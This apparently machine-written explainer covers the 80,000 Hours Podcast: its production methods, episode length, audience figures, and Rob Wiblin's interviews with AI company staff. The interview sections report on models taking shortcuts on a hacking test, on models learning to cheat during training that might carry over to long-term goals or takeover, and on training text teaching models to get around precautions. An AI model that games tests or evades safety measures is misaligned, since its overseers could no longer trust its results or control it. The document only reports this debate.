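# The 80,000 Hours Podcast: its long interviews and Rob Wiblin's way of questioning guests

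## What the show is and how an episode is made

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview show about large global problems and what people can do about them. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that has given career advice since 2011 and is named for the rough number of hours in a working life. The show grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Episodes often last several hours and come with full transcripts. Rob Wiblin, who trained in genetics and economics in Australia and worked there as a government research economist, launched the show and has been its main host from the start. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, the first episode came out in June 2017.

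For years the show covered a wide range of subjects, including lead poisoning, the chicken industry, the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and the surprising abilities of fish. In an interview about four years after the launch, the producer, Keiran Harris, said careful planning ought to prevent mistakes such as a year in which 80% of episodes were about AI. By late 2025 the team expected to devote about 80% of its episodes to AI, because it had come to believe it could do most for the long-run future by focusing on the transition to advanced AI. On the show's page in 2026, 80,000 Hours promises "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else".

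The fullest description of how the show works comes from that same interview with Harris and Wiblin. Kearney Capuano and Aaron Bergman, of the effective altruism group at Georgetown University, recorded it for their own new podcast, and 80,000 Hours released it in February 2022 on a second feed, 80k After Hours. In it, Wiblin and Harris describe their own work to two admirers. They also had the privileges they offer their own guests. Bergman mentioned on air that they seemed to have struck a question about consciousness from his list, though he asked it anyway. Harris warned listeners that Capuano, who could stay for only the first hour or so, would drop out and return because the editing had changed the order of the conversation. The interview is therefore good evidence of what the team did and intended in 2021, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

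### From research notes to a production team

Wiblin says he started the show because he was lazy. 80,000 Hours had chosen between five and ten problems it thought especially pressing, and he found that he could learn the most relevant things about them only by talking to people already working on them. Condensing each conversation into an article took a lot of effort, and he realized he could keep interviewing people, skip the articles and put the audio online.

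Harris was copy editing the website and had never worked on a podcast when Benjamin Todd, then the chief executive, asked him to help with the show about 14 episodes in. He had previously been a professional poker player, and had left a graduate programme in psychology after discovering effective altruism. He and Wiblin soon became, in his words, a "two-person organization within the organization". The early episodes had very plain web pages, but as the team grew more professional it added polished transcripts with links, and worked closely with the guests on them.

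Harris also coached Wiblin as a host. Early on, Wiblin was anxious and tried to sound like a radio presenter, speaking formally and aiming to phrase everything exactly right. Over the years, Harris's most frequent advice was to be himself, since he was funny and charismatic when the microphone was off. Both men thought the show improved as he did so. In 2021, Harris was still complaining about two of Wiblin's habits. He laughed at the grimmest subjects, which put some guests off, and he asked compound questions, such as what a study had found and what the guest wanted to work on next, which could only be answered with a long speech.

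By then four people made the show. Wiblin hosted it, and Harris produced and edited it. Harris also managed Ben Cordell, the audio engineer, and Katy Moore, who had taken over the transcripts from Sofia Davis-Fogel.

### Choosing the guest and writing the questions

Work on episodes began with a quarterly meeting, where Wiblin and Harris decided which topics they wanted to cover and looked for gaps in the back catalogue. Some gaps remained for practical reasons. For example, they had wanted an episode on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), but the researchers they approached asked to wait perhaps a year until their work was further along.

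Harris regarded the choice of guest as by far the most important decision, because editing can fix an episode that is too long or has weak sections, but not one with the wrong guest. He recommended test calls. If a guest has offered two hours, he would spend 20 minutes on a trial conversation and the rest recording. The producer then has to be ruthless about turning down brilliant people who explain things badly and good talkers who have little to say.

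The team was also cautious about certain topics and guests. Wiblin was wary of subjects in the news because he wanted most episodes to stay interesting for years. He thought politicians were too practised at evasion to be worth inviting. He also thought heads of large organisations were unlikely to make good guests, since they have so many people to keep happy, so he would note their names and wait for them to resign or retire. He preferred to interview authors on a book tour after they had done other shows, so that he could respond to what they had said there.

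The team applied these rules loosely. It had already made several quick episodes about COVID-19. Within months of the interview, it also released episodes with Andrew Yang, the former US presidential candidate, and Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government. In March 2022, only weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it released an episode on the reasons for the invasion.

The team prepared heavily for interviews. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Harris described five to ten pages of questions that the team sometimes did not use. Part of the aim was to avoid repeating what a guest had said elsewhere, which is also one reason the recordings are long. If a guest had already given a good introductory talk, the team might put it at the start of the episode and keep the interview for new material.

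Harris suggested writing down one's first questions before reading deeply into a guest's work, because an interviewer who has read five of the guest's papers will otherwise ask things that a newcomer cannot follow. Wiblin warned against asking questions that the guest may not be able to answer. People who work on animal rights had wanted him to ask guests exactly how to weigh one species' interests against another's, and he had come to see that a guest might not have an answer just because he wanted one.

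### Recording

Harris's main instruction to guests was not to lecture, as academics and authors tend to do. He asked them to pause every couple of minutes so that Wiblin could respond, even if only to say that something was interesting. This was harder in remote interviews, so he recommended video calls, where the speakers can at least see each other's faces. Wiblin tried to stop guests from keeping notes on the screen because, in his experience, a speaker's tone changes as soon as they look at text, and he tuned out when he heard the change.

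Recording time depended on the guest. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, author and polished speaker, recorded for two hours, and Harris published nearly all of it. With other guests, the team sometimes recorded for 10 to 14 hours across several sessions to make a two-hour episode. This let the show feature people who had good ideas but no podcast experience. Harris took some pride in never having heard from a listener who had noticed the edits.

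Towards the end of an interview, Wiblin often spent about half an hour on practical matters, such as what 80,000 Hours should recommend to someone who wants to work on the problem. He accepted that such a segment might be useful to only six people. The show could include these segments because it had philanthropic funding and did not need to keep every listener to cover its costs.

### Guest review

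Guests had more control over their interviews than most news organisations would allow. They could read the questions beforehand and strike out any they disliked. After the recording, the team sent them the transcript, and they could cut or re-record passages. Harris told guests that the show would never use anything against their wishes.

Wiblin conceded that letting guests withdraw remarks later makes for "a very softball interview", but argued that people speak more freely when they have that option. He had felt the difference as a guest on shows that didn't offer it. Harris added that a risk that works makes the interview perhaps 15% better, while one that goes wrong could be a disaster, so guests who can't withdraw remarks will nearly always be too careful.

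The argument is plausible, but guest review makes the show harder to study. When a transcript seems to be missing a hard question, a reader can't tell whether Wiblin never thought of it, the guest struck it out in advance, or the two discussed it at length and the guest cut the passage a week later. Wiblin also didn't think that review would make every guest speak more freely. He expected that anything interesting said by people in senior posts would have to be cut before publication.

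### Editing, transcript and show notes

Cordell first removed filler words, false starts and jumbled phrases from the recording, a job Harris had done himself in the early days. Harris then edited the content. He cut questions that had produced nothing useful, often because the guest had no good answer but felt obliged to give one. He sometimes cut whole sections that hadn't worked, and he also removed Wiblin's unsuccessful jokes.

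Harris then reordered the conversation to put the most engaging section first. Sometimes the opening that listeners heard had taken place three hours in. Reordering works only if the speakers have not tied one part to another, so he disliked hearing anyone say "as we were talking about earlier". He compared the job to a jigsaw. With ten hours of raw audio, he might drop one hour, arrange to re-record another and move the rest around until it fitted.

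Wiblin and Harris acknowledged that listeners hear guests sounding more fluent than they are, and only on the subject they know best. New guests often arrived nervous because they were comparing themselves with earlier guests they had heard only after editing.

Moore prepared the transcript and the links. Together with a summary, highlights and timed chapters, these make up the show notes, the text that accompanies an episode. For example, the page that 80,000 Hours published in spring 2026 for Wiblin's interview with a biosecurity specialist has bullet points listing the topics they discuss, including which AI tools for biology already exist and why AI's help is most dangerous when it goes to mid-tier actors rather than amateurs. According to a note, the interview was recorded on 16 January 2026, and the guest has since gone on secondment to the UK government and speaks only for himself.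 Credits for editing, music, camera work and transcripts come next, followed by announcements, the first about a new book from 80,000 Hours.

The chapters are useful in an episode this long. The notes for a 2026 interview with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, list more than a dozen. A listener who only wants to hear about the cost of Bengio's proposal for safer AI can start at one hour and 18 minutes. The last chapter begins an hour after that.

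### What has changed since 2024

Harris's archive on the 80,000 Hours website holds 204 episodes of the main show, the latest from November 2024. That month 80,000 Hours released an episode in which he interviewed Elizabeth Cox, who runs a production company, about whether fiction can improve the world. In *Bequest*, a post of 21 November about a television series he had written and failed to sell, Harris (2024) still introduced himself as the show's producer. Exactly when he left is unclear. One podcast directory still had his first name in the show's author line in February 2026, but that is probably an old label. Neither he nor Cordell was on 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* page in November 2026.

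No single successor took over at once. The credits for 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025), a compilation of the year's best moments, list four video and audio editors, and Moore for coordination, transcripts and the website, but no producer. In an October job advert, *Open positions to grow our podcast team* (2025), 80,000 Hours said that the hosts were finding guests and shaping episodes themselves, and that it wanted to free them from some of this work. One role closely resembled Harris's old job and involved suggesting cuts, reordering segments and catching unclear passages. Another was for a researcher who would draft questions and look for cruxes, the beliefs that a disagreement depends on.

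Nick Stockton, a former senior editor at the publication AI Frontiers, has since become the producer. 80,000 Hours credits production of the Bengio episode to Stockton, Moore and an Elizabeth Cox, presumably the same person Harris interviewed.

The advert also shows a change in the team's leadership. Wiblin had managed the team and set its strategy as well as hosting. In 2025 Michelle Hutchinson, a philosopher by training who had earlier set up the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, became Director of Podcast so that he could concentrate on interviews. Eve McCormick became the team's chief of staff the same year. By November 2026 Hutchinson's title was Director of Studio and Strategy, and her Studio Team had 11 members, including Wiblin, compared with the four people who made the show in 2021.

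Some of the growth went into video, which the show adopted in late 2024. In August 2024 the credits were still for audio engineering. By the end of 2025 they were for video and audio editing, and the biosecurity and Bengio episodes each had a camera operator. The show edits heavily, and a cut that nobody can hear may be obvious on video because the speaker's head jumps. Adding video does not seem to have ended reordering, which 80,000 Hours still described as part of a producer's work a year later.

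Wiblin now shares the hosting with three others. Luisa Rodriguez, who had worked for the philosopher Will MacAskill and had been a guest in 2021, was the second host to join. Zershaaneh Qureshi, the third, had studied mathematics and philosophy and spent three years in the water industry before turning to AI risk. She introduced herself in June 2026 in *(Big reveal) Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast* (Qureshi, 2026), telling readers that hers was the unfamiliar voice they might have noticed over the previous six months. The fourth host is Tom Reed, previously at the UK's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours named three hosts in the show's description in April 2026 and had added Reed by August.

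The show has kept publishing full transcripts through these changes. When Qureshi posted her interview with Benjamin Todd in May 2026, she linked to a transcript alongside the video and the audio. It is less clear whether guests still review their interviews. The latest firm evidence is from 2021, when Harris and Wiblin described the practice in detail. The 2025 advert from 80,000 Hours described the editing work but did not mention guests' approval. The practice may well continue, since neither video nor new hosts would rule it out.

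## Why episodes run for hours, and what listening figures and surveys show

### The argument for long interviews

Much of the work of an interview comes before the recording. In the behind-the-scenes interview that 80,000 Hours released in 2022, Wiblin said that the host has to read the guest's book or get to know their worldview, and someone has to book a time and sort out the microphone. This preparation takes about as much work for a 20-minute conversation as for a four-hour one. He acknowledged that a longer recording takes more of the guest's time and a lot more of the editor's, but thought the show still gained by interviewing fewer people at much greater length.

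He also thinks that long interviews reach better material, and explained why in January 2021 in Clearer Thinking's *Self-Improvement and Research Ethics*, an interview with Spencer Greenberg. According to one listener's summary from memory, guests always have to cover the basics of an idea, and with enough time they also get to the main counterarguments, but they rarely have time for the replies to those, or for the replies to the replies. Three one-hour interviews with the same person will therefore cover much the same ground. Wiblin added that specialists know a great deal that nobody has written up, because writing is slow, and that a long conversation is an easy way to get it out of them.

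Harris said more bluntly that some guests repeat the same 60-minute routine on every podcast, and that if the show keeps them for three hours, they will have to say something new in the third.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts of the argument combine. Suppose preparing and booking an interview takes 12 hours of work, each published hour takes another four hours to record and edit, and a guest needs 40 minutes to explain the basics. Three shows interview her for an hour each, and a fourth for three hours.

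| Invented example | Three one-hour interviews | One three-hour interview |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and booking | 36 hours | 12 hours |
| Recording and editing | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Total work | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Time spent on the basics | 120 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Time left for other material | 60 minutes | 140 minutes |

The long interview spends more than twice as much time beyond the basics and takes half the work. This comparison still favors the short interviews, since their three hosts would probably raise the same first objections. Heavier editing would narrow the relative gap in work. If each published hour took 12 hours of work instead of four, the short interviews would take 72 hours in total and the long one 48.

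But the basics waste time only for listeners who already know them or can hear them elsewhere. If the three short interviews had been with three different guests, a newcomer would have learned the basics of three subjects and might well have preferred that. The table also leaves out the listeners' time, the subject of most of the complaints.

### Whether people keep listening

Wiblin looked at the show's data to see whether long episodes drive people away. He reported the results in the essay *Our data suggest people keep listening to podcasts even if they're very long*, which commenters quoted in an EA Forum thread started by HugoB. The audience between three and a half and four hours into an episode was two-thirds the size of the audience between 30 minutes and an hour in. Wiblin also found no relationship between an episode's length and how many people started it.

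The first result amounts to losing about 6.5% of the remaining audience every half hour, which is a slow decline. However, the comparison starts half an hour in, so it leaves out anyone who stopped before then. To use invented numbers again, if 1,500 people pressed play, 900 were still listening after half an hour and 600 reached the end, then two-thirds of the half-hour audience finished, but only 40% of those who started.

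The figure also depends on which guests the team gives long interviews, since only an interview of more than three and a half hours can have listeners at that point. The team cuts sections that don't work, and it has little reason to publish four hours with a dull guest. Wiblin said that people keep listening "at least so long as they're good". The figure therefore doesn't show what would happen if the show stretched an average two-hour conversation to four hours.

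The second result has a similar problem, because people who can't stand three-hour podcasts will probably stop following the show after a few attempts, or never start. The remaining listeners don't mind the length, so it isn't surprising that they start long episodes as readily as shorter ones. In a survey of radio fans reported in Podnews' *If a podcast is too long, a fifth of listeners never return*, two-thirds of weekly podcast listeners said they come back later to finish a podcast that is too long, while 21% said they never do. Any listeners the show loses this way would be missing from the figures for every later episode.

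One commenter in HugoB's thread suspected something like this. He found the episodes too long and had complained about it to others in effective altruism. A few of them loved the length, but he wondered whether people who had discovered the show in the last couple of years would too. Comparing new and old listeners would help answer this, but a better test would be to offer a random half of subscribers a 90-minute cut of an interview and the other half a three-hour cut of the same interview.

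Wiblin's data are more useful for the narrower decision of whether to cut the last hour of a conversation that is going well. There is good reason to keep it, since most people who got through the first hour are still listening, and he finds that the best moments often come after two and a half hours, when both speakers have relaxed.

### The size of the audience

The audience has grown every year since 2020. 80,000 Hours published these figures in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The hours are estimates and cover all the podcast's feeds. Hours and subscribers are rounded to the nearest hundred.

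| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews on the main feed | 24 | 29 | 33 | 31 | 45 |
| Engagement hours | 128,900 | 195,900 | 275,200 | 306,200 | 374,900 |
| Subscribers (YouTube, Spotify and Apple combined) | 32,400 | 41,200 | 60,700 | 78,400 | 99,400 |

Engagement hours, the estimated total time people spend listening or watching, nearly tripled in four years, and the number of subscribers slightly more than tripled. The 2024 total equals about 43 people listening day and night all year, or less than four hours per subscriber. The podcast directory Play Podcasts gives the median episode length as 2 hours 20 minutes, so the average subscriber gets through fewer than two episodes a year. This is a rough figure, because some people subscribe on two platforms, some have forgotten they subscribed, and others listen without subscribing. Still, it suggests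 that much of the listening comes from a fairly small group of people like Bergman, who said he had heard most of the episodes.

Nearly all the recent growth has come from video. Hours of engagement rose by 22% between 2023 and 2024, while listening on audio platforms such as Spotify and Apple was mostly flat. YouTube accounted for 20% of engagement time in 2024 and 64% in June 2025. By then, engagement for 2025 was running at an annual rate of 560,000 hours, about 50% more than in 2024. *Changes to the 80k podcast* (Hutchinson, 2025) gives the number of subscribers as about 127,000 in November 2025.

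80,000 Hours warned in its review that the YouTube growth may be less exciting than the same growth elsewhere, since viewers there may be less engaged. It had already found that its social media ads and YouTube sponsorships weren't attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It spent $4.8 million on them over two and a half years, then cut back in 2025.

80,000 Hours' biggest success on YouTube was also much shorter than a podcast episode. A separate video team made a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, and the film got nearly two million views in its first week. Views and hours aren't comparable, and a produced film differs from an interview. But a three-hour conversation is not the obvious way to introduce large numbers of people to the subject, if that is the aim.

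### Surveys of the show's influence

80,000 Hours wants to change what people do with their careers, and it measures whether it has done so mostly by asking them. Hutchinson cited two surveys as reasons to invest in the show. In one, from 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, asked people what had got them interested in working on global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. Of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% named the podcast as an important part of that influence. Respondents could name several 80,000 Hours programmes, and they named the podcast most often.

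The 45% is a share of the people influenced by 80,000 Hours, not of everyone surveyed. In a hypothetical survey where 80,000 Hours had influenced 400 of 1,000 respondents, the podcast would have mattered to 180 of them, or 18% of the sample.

The second survey, the 2024 EA Survey, covers people involved in effective altruism. In it, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other factor. It ranked second to personal connections as an influence on people's ability to do good, with 34% naming it among their largest influences. These figures are for 80,000 Hours as a whole, including its website, job board and one-to-one advice. Hutchinson said only that the podcast did about as well as things like EA Global, the movement's conferences, in influencing people's ability to have an impact.

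The surveys are decent evidence that many people now in the field listened to the show and valued it, but much weaker evidence that the show put them there. Both went to people who were already interested, so they leave out people who listened for 50 hours and changed nothing, or whom the show put off. Respondents also have to guess what they would have done without the show. A student may have found the podcast through an existing interest in AI safety and later remember the podcast as the cause of that interest. Wiblin said in 2021 that a "nontrivial number" of listeners had changed their plans, often influenced by the website or the wider community as well, which makes the podcast's own effect hard to separate.

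He also guessed that the show's effect on how tens of thousands of people think about priorities might matter more than the career changes, though he admitted this was hard to support with evidence. Neither survey tests this guess or whether shorter episodes would have worked as well.

### Complaints about length

In a forum post, *Longform's missing mood*, Ben West objected to the show describing itself as "unusually in depth" as if that were something to boast about. He calculated that cutting one second from something 100,000 people listen to saves them about a day in total. Even if there is no shorter way to explain the ideas, he thinks the length is a reason for regret.

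The show's own numbers support him to some extent. In 2024 it had about 8,300 engagement hours for each new interview. If an editor could cut a tenth of each one without losing anything valuable, listeners would save around 830 hours per episode, far more than the editing would probably take. But it's hard to find a tenth that nobody would miss. Many people also listen while commuting or doing chores, so the time they spend listening isn't always lost.

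In reply, one reader said the highlights on each episode's web page were a good answer to this problem, and another commenter added that audio highlights were available on the 80k After Hours feed. West agreed that the team cared more about listeners' time than most podcasters do, but he called that a low bar and doubted that the show's guests would spend hours finding the most concise way to put things. He wasn't sure the team was doing anything wrong, but he still thought the regret was missing.

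HugoB loved the show but barely finished a third of an episode before the next one arrived. He thought 90 minutes was the ideal length and suggested a shorter main episode, with the detail in a bonus one. Someone else preferred to keep the full interview on the main feed and put a highlights version on a second channel. Another told him that he didn't have to listen to episodes as soon as they came out. One commenter defended the length but wanted tighter editing, and warned against changing the show to suit whichever listeners it might gain next.

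People have emailed Wiblin asking for episodes of half an hour instead of four hours. In 2021 he said they might be better off with the key points on the website. He conceded that a long interview puts less pressure on the host to ask the best possible question, which leads to what he called "verbal diarrhea".

By late 2025 the team sounded more open to change. A commenter on Hutchinson's post said that he zoned out during some episodes and avoided starting others because of their length, and he asked for pieces of 30 minutes to an hour. He is only one listener, but a count of plays among regular listeners could miss people like him. Hutchinson replied that the team wanted to experiment with length, among other things. The team had also begun putting more work into written "interview in a nutshell" sections, so that people could get the main points quickly or decide whether to hear the rest.

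### Complaints about AI, and what changed in 2026

The most popular comment on Hutchinson's post, with 108 points to the post's 79, was about the show's subject matter. Matt Lerner wrote that he had listened to the show less and recommended it less since its shift to AI. He thought AI was critically important but didn't enjoy hearing about it, and he said most people he knew outside effective altruism were sick of it. He thought many of them would have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later.

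Others agreed. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the change. An AI professional interested in safety found the AI episodes repetitive. Ozzie Gooen found non-technical AI content in general repetitive, because he kept hearing the same questions with little progress on them.

Wiblin had already said in 2021 that covering only the few problems the team thought most important would make the show "quite repetitive". Harris said in the same interview that their most popular episode so far, judged by feedback and listening time, was one about mental health with his colleague Howie Lempel.

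The repetition also weakens the argument for long episodes. A three-hour interview saves time by covering the basics once, but if four in five episodes are about AI, regular listeners will hear the same basics with each new guest.

Wiblin replied that he had independently started to worry that the show was becoming too narrow and repetitive. He agreed that it had moved too far from what people liked about it, and said he needed more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics. But he didn't promise to make it as interesting to the forum's readers as it used to be. He argued that a less interesting show can still be influential if it gives useful information to people who already work on AI. He also thought that an interview that repeats familiar points very well could persuade people who find it through YouTube's recommendations, even if it adds little for subscribers.

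He may be right about YouTube, and people who comment on the EA Forum have heard more about AI than almost anyone. But his reply is hard to reconcile with the original argument for long episodes. Someone who finds the show through a recommendation may never have heard the basics and has no particular reason to want a third hour.

Episodes in 2026 appear to have varied more in length than in subject. Long interviews continued, including one of nearly three hours with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in February and one of 2 hours 48 minutes in June with Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind. But the show also released a 25-minute essay in February on when to expect AGI, and two episodes in May with Benjamin Todd about careers, lasting 28 minutes and just over an hour. Play Podcasts counted 26 episodes by early June, a little more than one a week. In 2025 the team had considered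 publishing three a week, which would have been seven hours of listening at the median length.

The show still covered other subjects. In February it re-released an old interview about depression and anxiety, and 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists an April compilation of 17 experts, with pesticide bans and gene drives mentioned in its title. But 80,000 Hours changed the show's description. In February one directory still carried the old text, which offered "unusually in-depth conversations" about the world's most pressing problems. By late April 80,000 Hours promised conversations about artificial intelligence instead, and had removed the phrase West had objected to.

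In June Qureshi also invited forum readers to join an advisory group, whose members get a short survey after every episode and help the team decide on guests, topics and structure. She asked them to rate only the episodes they would have listened to anyway. That limits the work for volunteers, but it means the team will hear least from people who skip episodes, for example because they don't want another three hours on AI.

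## How Wiblin questions guests, judged from transcripts

### The method he describes

Wiblin thinks people overrate hostile interviews. In 80,000 Hours' 2021 behind-the-scenes interview, he said that interviews are supposed to seem serious when the host exposes the weak points in a guest's argument or shows that the guest is worse than people realised. He wanted instead to choose guests with an unusual and instructive view of the world and have them explain it until listeners could see the problem as they do. That takes time, many follow-up questions and a guest who doesn't feel threatened.

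When Wiblin disagrees, he raises his objection, lets the guest answer, and usually moves on. He settled on this after finding that guests very often just repeated themselves when he argued against them. He would rather spend the time on what else the guest thinks, and he trusts listeners to judge the answer.

He admits that some listeners assume he agrees with a guest because he doesn't say at the end that he is still unpersuaded. He wasn't sure what to do about it, since if he restated his disagreement he would feel obliged to let the guest reply, and the argument would start again. He hoped people would learn his views over time, but that doesn't help someone hearing their first episode.

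At that point he had never held a debate on the show, either with a guest he strongly disagreed with or between two guests. He blamed this partly on "cowardice", because he found it awkward to judge how hard to push somebody in front of a large audience. His choice of guests also limited disagreement. He tends to favour markets and wished he had found more guests who could argue against them, but this was hard because he didn't find the arguments very persuasive.

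### Pressing the same point

Wiblin presses harder than this in two later interviews with people at AI companies. The transcripts are edited, so he may have asked questions that do not appear in them.

The first interview is with Nick Joseph, a cofounder of Anthropic who ran the early, most expensive stage of training its Claude models. Wiblin recorded it in May 2024, and 80,000 Hours published it that August. It was mainly about Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, under which the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a weapon that could kill many people, and adds precautions when a model gets close to having them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the third version mostly dropped the word "commitment".

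Joseph liked the policy because it gave the company a commercial reason to succeed at safety, since it couldn't release a dangerous model until the precautions worked. Wiblin objected that everything depended on the good faith of the people applying it, because the policy was full of words such as "unlikely" and "substantial" and staff could decide how hard to look for a dangerous ability. Joseph called the criticism valid. He mentioned whistleblower protections and pressure from public discussion, but said that strict requirements would need regulation.

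Wiblin then compared the policy to company accounts, which outside auditors have to check. Joseph said he would also be more comfortable with an outside check, but that there weren't yet any established auditors whom everyone trusted to do it. Wiblin passed on the most common objection he had received on Twitter, that nothing legally stopped Anthropic from dropping the policy. Joseph answered that the board, the leadership and the staff would all have to go along with that. Wiblin brought up OpenAI, which had long pointed to its nonprofit board as a safeguard until, in his view, staff and perhaps investors effectively overruled it. He said he would rather rely on something more solid. Joseph defended Anthropic's arrangement, in which a trust with no financial stake elects part of the board, but agreed that company policies shouldn't replace regulation.

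Wiblin and Joseph thus went four rounds on one worry, though Wiblin's stated method allows only one. Wiblin brought a new argument each time, so they didn't go in circles. They also reached a crux, which is whether a company's internal rules can constrain it once most of the people inside want to break them. But Joseph had conceded the need for regulation in his first answer, which left little for either man to change his mind about.

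In the introduction he recorded afterwards, Wiblin called such policies "a solid step forward" that would eventually have to be written into law and overseen by outside auditors. Giving his opinion there makes listeners less likely to mistake his silence during the interview for agreement, but the guest can't respond to it.

His next objection produced more disagreement. Anthropic expected to need protection against state-backed hackers once its models became powerful enough, and nobody knew how to provide it. Wiblin thought the company would then have to pause, perhaps for years, or weaken its policy, and that it would be under strong pressure to weaken it. Joseph said Anthropic should pause, work on security and warn governments. He said people don't have to follow their incentives, and pointed out that Wiblin could probably earn more doing something other than a podcast.

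Wiblin didn't accept this and asked what would happen if months went by, other companies were less careful and the government did nothing. Joseph replied that companies face many risks of failure, and this was another. He was also more optimistic than Wiblin, because he expected the danger to be much clearer by then and governments to be more willing to act. Wiblin recalled the commentator Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias", the mistake of imagining that people in future will ignore obvious problems, and told Joseph, "I think you might be right."

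Wiblin didn't ask what evidence would be clear enough, or which government would have to act. The answers would have made Joseph's optimism easier to check later.

### Whether a promise can bind a company

The same problem came up with Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Wiblin interviewed him six months before 80,000 Hours published the transcript in June 2026. Shah opposed firm safety commitments because the best approach keeps changing. A few years earlier, researchers liked the idea of training models on more writing about AI alignment so that the models could help with the research. Now many would rather filter that material out, partly because it could teach a model how to get around the precautions. A company that had promised to include it would be stuck with a bad policy.

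Wiblin gave three reasons to make promises anyway. They can protect a company from future temptation and help competitors coordinate, and they give outsiders something specific to campaign for. Shah answered that they wouldn't work, because a company can get out of a promise made in a blog post if it wants to. He cited Anthropic, which had already softened some of its early wording, rightly in his view. Wiblin then asked about people who don't know whether to trust Shah and his colleagues. Shah recommended outside auditors with good access to the company or, failing that, a detailed public scorecard.

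So Wiblin suggested that companies could at least commit to giving auditors access. Shah thought this was better, but he could still imagine it backfiring if it forced a company to share details about weapons with an evaluator whose security was worse than Google's. He became more sympathetic to some commitments but kept his main point that a public promise doesn't bind anyone.

The third version of Anthropic's policy gives Shah some support. The company's justification was related to Shah's argument about changing circumstances, so the new version doesn't show that Anthropic gave in to commercial pressure. But Wiblin had worried in 2024 about how firmly the policy would bind the company, and Anthropic was able to loosen the language on its own.

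### Finding the crux, or leaving it

The best exchange in the Shah interview is about Google DeepMind's safety report on its Gemini 3 Pro model. Wiblin brought three complaints from Zvi Mowshowitz, a former guest who blogs about AI safety. One was that the company had treated a model's shortcut on a hacking test as reassuring. Shah said this was wrong because the company had counted the shortcut as a success, which made the model look more dangerous. He then raised what he remembered as Mowshowitz's bigger objection, that the report gave no figures for a second hacking test that had been central to the decision that the model was safe. Shah explained that this test was still being built and that the details would probably change.

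Wiblin asked whether it wasn't "awfully convenient" that the test was good enough to clear the model but not good enough to publish. Shah replied that checking the test properly would take the detail of an academic paper, and that his team did publish papers. Wiblin said people read the document released with the model instead of papers.

After another round, Wiblin identified the main disagreement as one over the report's purpose. Shah saw it as a formal record that the company had judged the model safe, while critics wanted an alarm that the company couldn't switch off. Wiblin added that outsiders can predict how a company will treat dangerous models only from how it treats today's. Shah divided outsiders' requests into those that improve safety and those that make a company "pay costs to signal allegiance", and said he would refuse the second kind. Wiblin objected that "allegiance" was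 unfair and that showing willingness to spend resources was a normal way to earn trust, but Shah kept his position.

This is good interviewing. Shah also acknowledged the third complaint, about moving goalposts, saying that better tests can look much like that from outside. But Wiblin missed a contradiction. Shah's favourite scorecard, AI Lab Watch, is the work of one man, Zach Stein-Perlman, whom Shah had praised for reading every company's safety reports closely. If Shah wants outsiders to rely on that scorecard, Stein-Perlman needs informative reports. Wiblin mentioned the scorecard while summarising Shah's position, then moved to another argument.

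The interview's opening is weaker. In his summary of the episode, Wiblin promised that he "pushes back on the case for AI optimism". For the first ten minutes, he and Shah discussed whether advanced AI would end up with goals that lead to catastrophe, which Shah thought plausible but unlikely. Wiblin listed several well-known counterarguments and asked if Shah found any persuasive. Shah answered that companies train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, so a model that learns to cheat will probably learn to cheat over a similar period, not to plan a takeover. He conceded that the cheating might carry over to long-term goals and that he had no argument to rule this out.

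His optimism depended mainly on that, so the obvious next question was why he thought it unlikely. In the published transcript, Wiblin instead asked which other common arguments Shah wanted to answer. Wiblin soon dropped the subject, explaining that he could spend a whole episode on it with many guests and that every episode would start to sound the same. That concern is fair given the complaints about repetition, but regular listeners got a list of familiar objections and little about the point where Shah was least sure.

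### Questions with several parts

Harris complained about Wiblin's compound questions in 2021, but Wiblin was still asking them three years later. In one turn he asked Joseph how many staff worked on the safety tests, how long the tests took, whether this was a big process and whether it was fairly standardised. Joseph replied that multiple teams were involved and that testing with people cost more than automated testing. He didn't say how many staff worked on the tests or how long they took. Wiblin later suggested a delay on the order of weeks, and Joseph accepted that estimate.

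Wiblin dropped a more important question in the same way. Anthropic's policy appeared to let the company go ahead with something dangerous if a less careful competitor was far enough ahead. Wiblin asked whether he had read this correctly, and whether the exception might defeat the whole policy because it was quite likely to apply. Joseph said Anthropic meant it as a last resort, not a loophole. That didn't address how likely the exception was to apply, but Wiblin moved on. He returned to the problem of competitors about 15 minutes later, but not to the exception.

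He also sometimes answers for the guest. He suggested to Joseph that Anthropic should practise its strictest precautions before it needed them, then guessed the response would be that this was enormously expensive and would look over the top. Joseph agreed and added a few details. This saves time and shows that Wiblin understands the other side, but it means the guest doesn't have to defend his position himself.

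A single question can get a clearer answer. A listener wanted to know whether Shah's team could veto a model it considered unsafe. Shah disliked the adversarial framing but answered clearly that his team's role is advisory and that Google's chief executive makes the final decision if they disagree.

Wiblin's habit of summarizing at length what a guest has just said is more useful. After Shah spent several minutes on theories of economic growth, Wiblin restated them in plainer language, and Shah called it a "great summary". When Wiblin did the same for the architecture of language models, he mixed up "wide" and "deep", and Shah could correct him before listeners picked up the mistake.

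### Sam Bankman-Fried before the collapse

Wiblin interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in February 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The transcript (80,000 Hours, 2022) now opens with a notice, dated six days after the bankruptcy filing, in which the organisation says it no longer endorses the episode's presentation of him as a positive example.

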